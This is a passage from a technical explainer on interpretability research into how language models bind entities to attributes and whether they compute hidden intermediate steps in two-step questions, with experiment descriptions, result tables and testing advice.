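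## Testing how a model ties entities to their attributes

Questions about who has which attribute are well suited to interchange interventions. Take the text "Maria lives in Rome. Omar lives in Cairo." and the question "Which city does Omar live in?" Swapping the two cities in the text changes the right answer from Cairo to Rome but leaves the bag of concepts the same. A model that represented only the bag could therefore narrow the answer to two cities, but couldn't reliably pick the right one.

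To do better, the model has to bind each person to a city. The pairs are arbitrary, so it can't have learned them in training and has to record them in its activations as it reads.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a tag, called a binding identifier, to the activations of both members of a pair. For an entity e and an attribute a in the k-th pair of a text, the activations are

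entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms depend only on the word, and the b terms only on the pair. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) need not be equal, but the model must be able to match them. To answer a question about Omar, it selects the city whose b vector matches Omar's.

Addition preserves the pairing here because each word keeps its own activation. If the model added all four activations into one vector, the sum would be the same however the people and cities were paired, because it would contain each word and each identifier once.

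Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions, mainly on LLaMA 30B, using texts that link people to countries and questions that ask for the capital. One is that the activation at a word contributes only the word and its identifier. If France is the first country in one text and Japan is the first in another, copying the activation at "Japan" over the one at "France" should make the model answer "Tokyo" for the first person without changing its answer for the second. Such replacements had the predicted effect.

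The other prediction is that a word's position matters little once the word has its identifier. LLaMA applies position information only when attention compares two tokens, so a researcher can change a word's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the two names' apparent positions until they had swapped. If the model used position to bind names to countries, its answers should have switched too, but they hardly changed. When they shifted the countries instead, the model became slightly more likely to answer with a country as it moved later, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, not as part of the binding.

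A more direct test changes only the identifiers. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first two encode the country, and the third is the identifier, which is 1 in the first pair and −1 in the second. "France" in the first pair is [1, 0, 1], and "Thailand" in the second is [0, 1, −1]. Over many texts, the first two numbers have the same average in both pairs, so subtracting the first pair's average activation from the second's leaves [0, 0, −2]. Adding this to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" gives [1, 0, −1] and [0, 1, 1]. The countries are the same but the identifiers are swapped, so the model should match each person with the other's city.

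Feng and Steinhardt estimated the real differences from 500 samples. The table shows how often the model ranked the original answer above the other person's, after a correction for its general tendency to rank some answers higher.

| Identifiers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
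| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of identifiers reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The identifiers also work with new words. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers and inserted ones estimated from other tasks. Identifiers from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 31% for random vectors. Since the shape sentences contain no people or countries, this is in effect a held-out filler test, and the result is largely positive. Identifiers from sentences that list both people before both countries gave 87% accuracy, so the mechanism doesn't require each pair to have its own sentence.

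Weighted sums of identifiers also worked as identifiers if the sums were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. This suggests that identifiers occupy a continuous region of a subspace spanned by a few directions, called the binding subspace.

The finding that position matters little is compatible with later evidence that activations encode the order of the pairs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes research from 2024 that found this order encoded in a few directions in the entities' activations. Patching along these directions makes the model pair an entity with a different attribute. Both results can hold because the identifier can encode that a pair came second, and the activation keeps this information even if a researcher later changes the word's apparent position.

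Models don't always use identifiers. In a multiple-choice task where each option had a letter, Feng and Steinhardt found that the model stored the letter and the option together at the end of the option's text. Copying the activations of an option's last two tokens from one text to another switched almost all the answers, although those tokens were the same in both texts.

### When one token has to hold two pairs

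Binding by addition relies on separate activations, so it should fail when one word belongs to two pairs. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." At "food", the model has to record both who prepares it and who consumes it.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance at naming what each person prepares or consumes, and several much larger models made regular mistakes. A model that recorded one pairing at each object and guessed the other could reach 75%, so a score that high does not show that a model tracks both pairings. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable on the original sentences, and may have developed a better way of binding or a way to avoid the problem.

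Bogdan and Lindsey also found bindings that a probe can read but the model uses for only some purposes. In lists of characters, Alice's trait is readable both at her own tokens and at those of the next character, Bob. They used patching to test which copy Qwen3-32B uses. Patching Alice's tokens changed the model's answer about who was tall, but patching Bob's did not. The copy at Bob's tokens did, however, affect answers to "Who came after Alice?" A tester who asked only one of these questions would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

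### Reading out whole propositions

If identifiers mark which words belong together, a probe can use them to recover complete statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built such a probe for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training in following instructions. It works in three steps:

1. For each kind of word (names, countries, occupations and foods), a linear probe checks every token and reports which word of that kind it represents, if any.
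2. A similarity score measures how well the identifiers at two tokens match.
3. For each country, occupation or food, the method chooses the name with the highest score and outputs a statement such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

The method is itself compositional, because its probes use only 70 word vectors and one similarity score to cover the 1,200 possible statements that pair one of forty names with one of thirty countries.

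To find the directions for the score, the researchers first erased the binding in texts about two people by moving both identifiers to their midpoint, which left the model guessing. They then asked which small change x to the names' activations and y to the attributes' would together restore the right answers. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answers, the relevant quantity is the matrix

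H = ∂²F/∂x∂y

at x = y = 0. This mixed derivative picks out changes that help only in combination, as matching identifiers should. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap two people's attributes. They also worked in texts about three people, although the researchers had calculated H from texts about two.

The researchers trained the word probes on simple templates and tested the whole method on three kinds of text, with six statements about two people in each text. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. Overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one of six output statements is wrong, the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71, because five statements appear in both lists and seven appear in at least one.

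| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| The stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Many of the errors probably came from misidentifying words rather than from binding them incorrectly. On the stories, the four word probes found the correct set of words in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of texts. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed together in about 68% of texts, not far above the 55% in which the full output was correct. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced the overlap on the templates to 0.33, the score for three right statements and three wrong ones. The binding subspace therefore provides information about which entity has which attribute, which the word probes lack.

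The probe can also be right when the model's answers are wrong. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the templates, the share of texts on which the model gave six right answers fell from 100% to 7%. The probe got all six right on 98% of texts.

The score is less reliable when a text mentions more people. In a text about three, it didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. It also partly reflects word order. The probes can detect only words on a fixed list, so the stories test new wording but not new fillers.

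### Three ways to find the answer

The early evidence for a tag based on order came mostly from texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied texts with up to 20 pairs. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two main tasks. One was about objects in boxes, and the other was about musicians who each play a kind of music on an instrument. They tested two of the models on ten tasks in all.

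They compared three mechanisms that could find the answer to a question such as "What does Ann love?"

- The positional mechanism finds the number of Ann's pair and returns the food in the pair with that number.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model has picked up earlier from the rest of the pair.

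The reflexive mechanism is useful because information flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a name with "tea" attached. However, the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim".

On ordinary text, all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed interchange interventions in which they disagree, as in this example:

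| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the activation at the last token of the source into the base run, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. If the activation contains a position, it points to the second pair, so the model should answer "jam". If it contains the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

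"Pie" is also the source's answer, so the patch might have copied a finished answer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which doesn't occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So the activation at the usual layer seems to contain a pointer that works only if the word is in the base.

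With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the one the positional mechanism pointed to, so the model seems to represent middle positions only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it asked for the last. Both mattered when it asked for the middle item. The pattern was similar in all nine models.

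Longer lists also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter texts until all had the same length. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. But with filler sentences totalling 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

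To combine the mechanisms, the researchers predicted a score for each group i in the list:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups P, L and R, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on P. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on L and R. The table compares the formula's predictions with the average output of Gemma 2 2B on the music task. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

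| Version of the formula | Asks for first item | Asks for second item | Asks for third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, as a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

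Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula, which scores 0.95, and a single position, whose score of 0.44 is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The bell curve alone, which averages 0.76, is a fairer comparison. The full formula is still clearly better, and its 44 adjustable numbers are too few to memorise the thousands of distributions behind these scores. But it predicts averages over many texts rather than individual answers, and it describes runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms conflict. The 20% for middle positions is therefore not the share of ordinary questions that the model answers by position.

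### Whether the mechanism depends on the word

A rule that uses only shared properties can depend on a pair's place in the list but not on which name the pair contains. Such a rule can use a positional tag, because the second pair has the same tag whether it consists of Joe and jam or Ann and pie. The lexical and reflexive signals differ from word to word, so the rule cannot use them. An average over many names would cancel them out, so Feng and Steinhardt's averaging could find only tags that different words share.

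A lexical mechanism can follow a general rule rather than a lookup table. "Find the pair that contains the name in the question" is such a rule, and it satisfies the exchange condition. If "Ann" and "Joe" trade places in both the text and the question, following the rule gives the same food as before. But the model might match common names well and rare ones badly, and averaging results over names would hide this. To check whether the model matches every name in the same way, a tester should report accuracy for each name separately, including some held-out names.

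A model can answer well without using a tag that different words share. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA and ABB. To test for shared representations of A and B, they averaged the activations for each over many tokens and swapped the two averages. In models trained on data where any token could be A or B, the swap made 98% of answers follow the other pattern. When each token was always A or always B in training, the swap changed almost no answers, although the models still answered nearly perfectly on data similar to their training data. Li and Webb found that diverse training data also encouraged models to develop binding identifiers in a task with entities and attributes.

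### Different attention heads in different models

The experiments so far examine the information in the activations, while others look for the components that move it. Each attention layer contains several heads, which independently move information between tokens. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) compared three models with about one billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The models had to supply the missing city in prompts such as "Maria lives in Rome. Omar lives in Cairo. Omar lives in".

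Xu screened for heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct city, then ablated the top five by replacing their outputs with averages. The table shows each model's normal accuracy, followed by the change in percentage points after ablating different sets of heads.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Top five from the screen | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
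| Top five after filtering | −16.2 | −0.8 | +3 |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Random heads in the same layers as the top five | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to solve the task raised accuracy to 86.4%. Four of these five heads mainly attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and apparently interfere with the answer. Xu then filtered out such heads and selected the next best ones. Removing this new set cut accuracy from 49.0% to 32.8%. The filter failed on the other models. In OLMo, it excluded heads that helped with the task. Accuracy in OLMo and OLMoE fell most when Xu removed previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

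Xu concludes that the screening method works across models but the circuit it finds does not, and recommends removing heads one at a time to see which help and which interfere. This is good advice, because the attention pattern alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about Pythia. The filtered result is less decisive than it looks. Removing Pythia's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, lowered its score by 13.8 points, but removing random heads also lowered it by 7.6.

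The prompt makes such copying easy because "Omar lives in" has already appeared word for word. A model can look up the phrase and repeat the token that followed it, without representing Omar and Cairo as a pair. Previous-token heads would help with this, because matching a phrase requires knowing the order of its words. The study may therefore be better evidence of how these models copy than of how they bind. It also doesn't contradict the similar pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found across nine models, since different heads can deliver the same information.

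### What to vary

The number of pairs should range from two to at least 20. With only two pairs, a patch at the last token has two possible results, which is too few to distinguish the three mechanisms from each other and from "no effect". Distinguishing all four requires at least four pairs. Longer lists are needed to test whether a positional tag still works in the middle of the list.

The tester should randomize the order of the pairs and ask about every position in the list. Each position should be scored separately, since high scores at the two ends can hide failures in between. Some texts should list all the names before any attributes, so that the model cannot use a shared sentence as a clue to which name and attribute go together.

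Tests need to vary distance separately, by adding filler sentences between pairs and between the last pair and the question. When the number of pairs changes, padding can keep the total length constant.

Some questions should ask for the attribute ("Which city does Omar live in?") and others for the entity ("Who lives in Cairo?"), because the model may rely on a lexical mechanism for one and a reflexive mechanism for the other. The wording should differ from the text's to prevent simple copying. When the model is wrong, the tester should record whether it named another person's city or something else, since only the first error suggests that binding failed.

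Finally, some texts should change the facts partway through, for example by moving an object from one box to another. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the final token's activation in Llama 3.1 70B does not encode the overall state after such changes. It also warns that accuracy can look too high in these tests, because most objects are absent from most boxes, so a probe that always answers "not present" is usually right.

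## Testing whether a model computes the intermediate step of a two-step question

The binding tests used facts given in the prompt. A question can also depend on two facts that the model learned in training, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" A model that answers in steps first recalls that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, then that he was born in 1946. If x is the film, f maps a film to its director, and g maps a person to their birth year, the answer is g(f(x)).

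A model might compute f(x), here "Spielberg", on the way to the answer, or it might go straight from "Jaws" to "1946", perhaps because its training text paired the two. Both mechanisms give the same output, as with Evans's two speakers, so researchers try to tell them apart by looking for "Spielberg" in the activations between the question and the answer.

### Early searches for the hidden step

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMA 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They compared the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the one at the end of a similar phrase about another song. The first activation favoured the name "Stevie Wonder" more strongly in about 70% of cases. Editing it to favour the name even more moved the model's answer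 towards its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

The results varied widely between types of question. Yang and colleagues found the two-step pathway in more than 80% of prompts for up to 23% of the 52 types. The evidence for the first step grew with the size of the model, but the evidence for the second did not.

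Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, read the activations with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. Given an activation from "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model might write "John Lennon". Across six models, Patchscopes recovered the intermediate name at the end of the first step in 41% to 78% of questions, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last token.

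Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes finish the first step too late, when the remaining layers can no longer look up the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so the model could process them again. This corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. However, they counted a question as corrected if copying between any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

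The clearest single example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can depend on both. Anthropic has since reported that patterns in a part of Claude's activations called the J-space also mediate intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out.

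### Two mechanisms in the same model

The most direct comparison of the two mechanisms is by Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, a paper from October 2025 that they revised in 2026. Their tasks all have the form g(f(x)) but differ widely in content:

- Language: give the antonym of a word in Spanish, German or French.
- Arithmetic: add 10 to a number and double the result.
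- Spelling: drop a word's last letter and reverse the rest.
- Colour: rotate a colour's hue and name the new colour.
- Facts: give the birth year of a song's artist or a film's director, or the headquarters of the company behind a product.

Each prompt shows some solved examples and then a new input, such as "Heartbreak Hotel". The answer is "1935", the year its singer, Elvis Presley, was born. Most prompts don't mention the steps. Earlier studies spelled them out in the question, which could encourage a model to follow them.

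Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate value with the logit lens. For an activation h, the lens computes

LogitLens(h) = W · norm(h)

where norm rescales the activation and W is the output layer's matrix, which gives every token a score. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the highest-scoring token is the one the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

They scored each value by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by its place in the lens's ranking, so fourth place scores 0.25. At each layer, they took the highest score at any token from the query onwards. Suppose the input is "hot" and the answer is "frío", the Spanish for "cold". If the model works in steps, "cold" should score highly in the middle layers, before or while "frío" rises to the top. The lens ranks only single tokens, so they represented each value by its first token and left out items in which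 two values shared a first token.

In Llama 3 3B, some correct answers came with a strong trace of the intermediate value and others with none. Translating a word's antonym into Spanish usually left a trace, whereas finding the birth year of a film's director usually did not. Khandelwal and Pavlick call processing with a trace compositional and processing without one direct. The strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and in four other models r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Within single tasks, the trace also often appeared when the model got the final answer wrong.

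A model may also reach the answer through a different intermediate value. It can get from "hot" to "frío" by translating first, through "caliente", and a tester who looked only for "cold" would wrongly conclude that the model had skipped the intermediate step. The language, arithmetic, spelling and colour tasks allow a second route of this kind, so Khandelwal and Pavlick tracked both f(x) and g(x) for them. The factual tasks do not allow one because, for example, a film has no birth year.

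A strong trace of "cold" in the activations doesn't prove that the model computed it as an intermediate step, because "hot" may activate "cold" whatever the task. A useful baseline would be to ask the model for the Spanish translation of "hot" and measure how strongly "cold" appears.

### Why some tasks leave no trace

Khandelwal and Pavlick's explanation concerns embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to items of vocabulary at its input and output. A task is a translation, in the geometrical sense, if adding one fixed vector t to any input's embedding gives the answer's embedding:

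out(g(f(x))) ≈ in(x) + t

A model could solve such a task by adding t, without computing f(x). The closer a task came to this form, the weaker its intermediate trace was (r² = 0.65). The relationship was about as strong in the four other models (r² = 0.61 to 0.75).

Antonyms don't fit the form. Suppose one coordinate represents temperature, with "hot" and "caliente" at 1 and "cold" and "frío" at −1. Getting from "hot" to "frío" takes a shift of −2, but getting from "cold" to "caliente" takes a shift of +2. No single t can produce both shifts, and the same problem arises for any task that swaps the members of a pair.

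Films may be easier because a title can suggest roughly when the film came out, and directors are usually born a few decades before their films come out. One shift could then give about the right birth year for many films. The scoring may also help, because Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so the first token of "1946" is "194", which identifies only the decade.

The correlation is imperfect evidence for this explanation. Each data point is a task, and several tasks are closely related, such as the three that translate antonyms. The fit of a translation to the second step alone predicts the trace nearly as well (r² = 0.51), although the fit to the first step barely predicts it (r² = 0.02). Khandelwal and Pavlick observed the geometry without changing it, so they cannot rule out that something else determines both the geometry and the mechanism.

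### From "not decodable" to "not computed"

A model may have computed the intermediate value even if the logit lens finds no trace of it. The lens detects only information in the form that the output layer reads, and a model may store an intermediate value in another form. Biran and colleagues found early-layer activations from which Patchscopes could recover the name, even though the lens did not rank it near the top.

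Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with another version of Patchscopes. The traces looked broadly similar, but the relationship with embedding geometry weakened from 0.65 to 0.30. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the intermediate values simply align better with the logit lens. But part of the original relationship may reflect how well the logit lens detects those values, not whether the model computes them.

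They also ran an activation patching check on pairs of tasks that share a first step, such as antonym–Spanish and antonym–German. Suppose the base input is "hot", with the answer "frío", and the source input is "big", with the German answer "klein" ("small"). If a patch from the source transfers only the intermediate value "small", the model should answer "pequeño", the Spanish for "small".

| Output | What it combines | Average change in score |
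|---|---|---|
| frío | Base word, base language | −0.95 |
| kalt | Base word, source language | −0.40 |
| pequeño | Source word, base language | +0.20 |
| klein | Source word, source language | +0.24 |

The rise for "pequeño" is evidence that the patched activation contained "small" and that later layers used it. But the patch was much better at removing the old answer than at producing the predicted one. It raised "klein" slightly more than "pequeño", so it probably also carried the source's answer or its instruction to use German.

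The antonym tasks showed the clearest effects. For the two tasks about companies, patching had a larger effect on items with a strong trace than on items with a weak one. This supports the view that a readable intermediate value often contributes to the model's answer. The results are weaker evidence that the other items lack an intermediate value, because every patch went to the layer and position where traces typically peak. Both the lens and the patch would have missed a value stored elsewhere or in another form.

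The order in which values become readable is also uncertain evidence of how a model reaches its answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate value became readable at the subject's token, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts at once and then select among them. They found no such reversal for two-step questions, so the intermediate value may become readable first there as much because the chain is short as because of how the model computes the answer.

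### Swapping in the same entity from another context

Another kind of patch requires no decoding. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about arbitrary symbols. In a two-step question, they replaced the activation for the intermediate entity with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact. If the network represents the entity the same way in both contexts, its answer should stay the same.

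Early in training, most answers were not preserved. The share preserved later rose, at about the same time as accuracy on new combinations of facts. The network therefore seems to have moved from using a separate vector for each context to using one that worked across contexts, which a general rule requires.

The same approach could settle the question about films. Suppose the base question is "In what year was the director of *Psycho* born?" (1899) and the source question is "Who is married to Kate Capshaw?" (Steven Spielberg). If patching makes the model answer "1946", Spielberg's birth year, the later layers must be able to go from a person to a birth year. The source question mentions no film, so a stored link between films and years cannot explain the result. An answer of "Spielberg" would mean the patch had copied the source's finished answer, and "1899" would mean it had no effect.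 The tester should try many layers and positions before concluding that no shared intermediate value exists.

### Facts that have never been a second step

Zhang and colleagues' networks learned every individual fact, but only some of the facts appeared in two-step training questions. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, although the lower layers still formed the correct intermediate value.

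Their explanation is that training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to start from an entity and look up a fact about it, because the lower layers find the answer to a one-step question and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Sharing weights between the top four layers and the bottom four, so that the same layers handle both steps, let the network generalise to all the kinds of question in the test.

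*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar limit with invented biographies written in ordinary English. A model that answered 97% of one-step questions correctly scored near 0% on two-step questions. Adding two-step material to its training helped with new questions about the people in that material, but not with questions about other people. This is in effect a held-out filler test, and the model failed it in all nine formats tested.

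Larger models can do better when at least one fact comes from their original training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B, failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. A natural fact has probably appeared in many contexts, perhaps including some that required using it as a step. Tests on invented facts may therefore underestimate what a model can do with facts it knows well, but tests on natural facts allow more shortcuts.

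### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both steps correctly on their own. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the gap fell from 72% for Llama 3 1B to 39% for Llama 3 405B, with smaller drops at larger sizes. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The o4-mini figure is weak evidence about hidden steps, because a model that writes down an intermediate answer such as "Spielberg" can then read it from its own text.

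*Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that some of the gap may come from unreliable recall of the individual facts rather than a failure to combine them. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Even if it combines facts perfectly, it will recall both correctly on only 81% of two-step questions. A tester who checked each fact once would report a gap of 19%. The paper therefore counts a failure only if the model has shown stable knowledge of each fact. Written reasoning reduced the remaining failures by a factor of three to five, so many of them seem to come from answering immediately.

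Recent small models still answer two-step questions much less reliably than questions about the individual facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 20 pairs of facts. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in the first wording. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases the model apparently found f(x) but failed to apply g, which you couldn't tell from an accuracy score alone.

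In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested larger models on questions that are hard to guess or memorise, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt continued with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
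|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed only 9.7% on two steps. Missing knowledge cannot explain most failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly but did worse than Opus 4 on the combined questions. (Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, and puts the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%.)

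If running out of layers, the explanation Biran and colleagues give, were the only problem, filler should not help this much. Extra tokens give the model more positions to work in, but the longest chain of computation still passes through the same number of layers.

Large models can also chain facts that the prompt supplies. Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and gave them seven short sentences: three stating birth years, three stating that one person was born in the same year as another, and one asking for a year. None of the models reliably beat guessing. Whether a model can take a silent second step therefore seems to depend heavily on its scale and training,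 so results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

### Reporting the results item by item

A model may answer two questions of the same form, g(f(x)), in different ways, going through the director for one film and answering directly for another. This difference is lost in an average. If half of the items have a trace of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average is 0.5, which describes none of them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar split in the four other models they tested, where between 77% and 85% of items had either a very strong or a very weak trace.

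The choice of questions also affects which mechanism a study finds. Biran and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". This is sensible for studying how two-step recall works, but it removes many of the questions that a model answers directly, so the remaining ones can't show how common two-step processing is.

For each item, a tester should record the model's answers to both single steps in several wordings, its answer to the combined question, and whether a wrong answer was the intermediate value. The tester should also record the strongest trace of f(x), that of g(x) if the task allows a second route, and the effect of patching. Plotting all the items shows whether they fall into two groups or spread out evenly, and whether any groups match features such as how famous the film is. If they do, the mechanism depends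 on which film the question names, and the claim that the model composes "film" with "director's birth year" by a general rule is too broad.

A tester can also check each item by editing the model's knowledge. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls a combined fact directly, changing one of the underlying facts will not change the combined fact. A tester could edit the model so that it gives 1950 as Spielberg's birth year, then ask when the director of each of his films was born. If the answer for a film changes to 1950, the model probably answers that question by first identifying Spielberg.

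## A full test of whether activations record who acted on whom

Finding "Spielberg" in an activation shows that the concept is present, but not what the model represents Spielberg as having done. In 2026, one team identified a small part of the residual stream whose concepts are used in many different operations, and a second team tested whether that part records who acted on whom.

### The Jacobian lens

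The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if the later layers would pass it on unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces this assumption with an estimate of what the later layers usually do.

If we nudge one number in the activation at layer ℓ and token t, the final layer's activations change slightly, both at t and at later tokens t′. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. It differs from text to text, so the researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand texts:

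J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

JLens(h) = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. A word's lens vector is its row of W·J_ℓ, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed this average mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and concluded that it mostly reflects a few concepts that the model will express soon.

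The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights:

h_J = a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + ak·vk

The J-space component of a real activation is the closest such sum. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

The researchers exchange two concepts by finding how much of each lens vector the activation contains and swapping the two amounts. Suppose the vector for "France" is [1, 0, 0], the vector for "China" is [0.6, 0.8, 0], and the activation is [3, 0, 5]. The activation contains 3 units of "France" and none of "China". The swap removes 3 units of "France", [3, 0, 0], and adds 3 units of "China", [1.8, 2.4, 0], which gives [1.8, 2.4, 5]. The third number stays the same because it is zero in both vectors.

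Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports this swap on four questions about France. Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. If the model represented France with an unrelated vector for each kind of question, a single swap would probably not have changed all four answers correctly.

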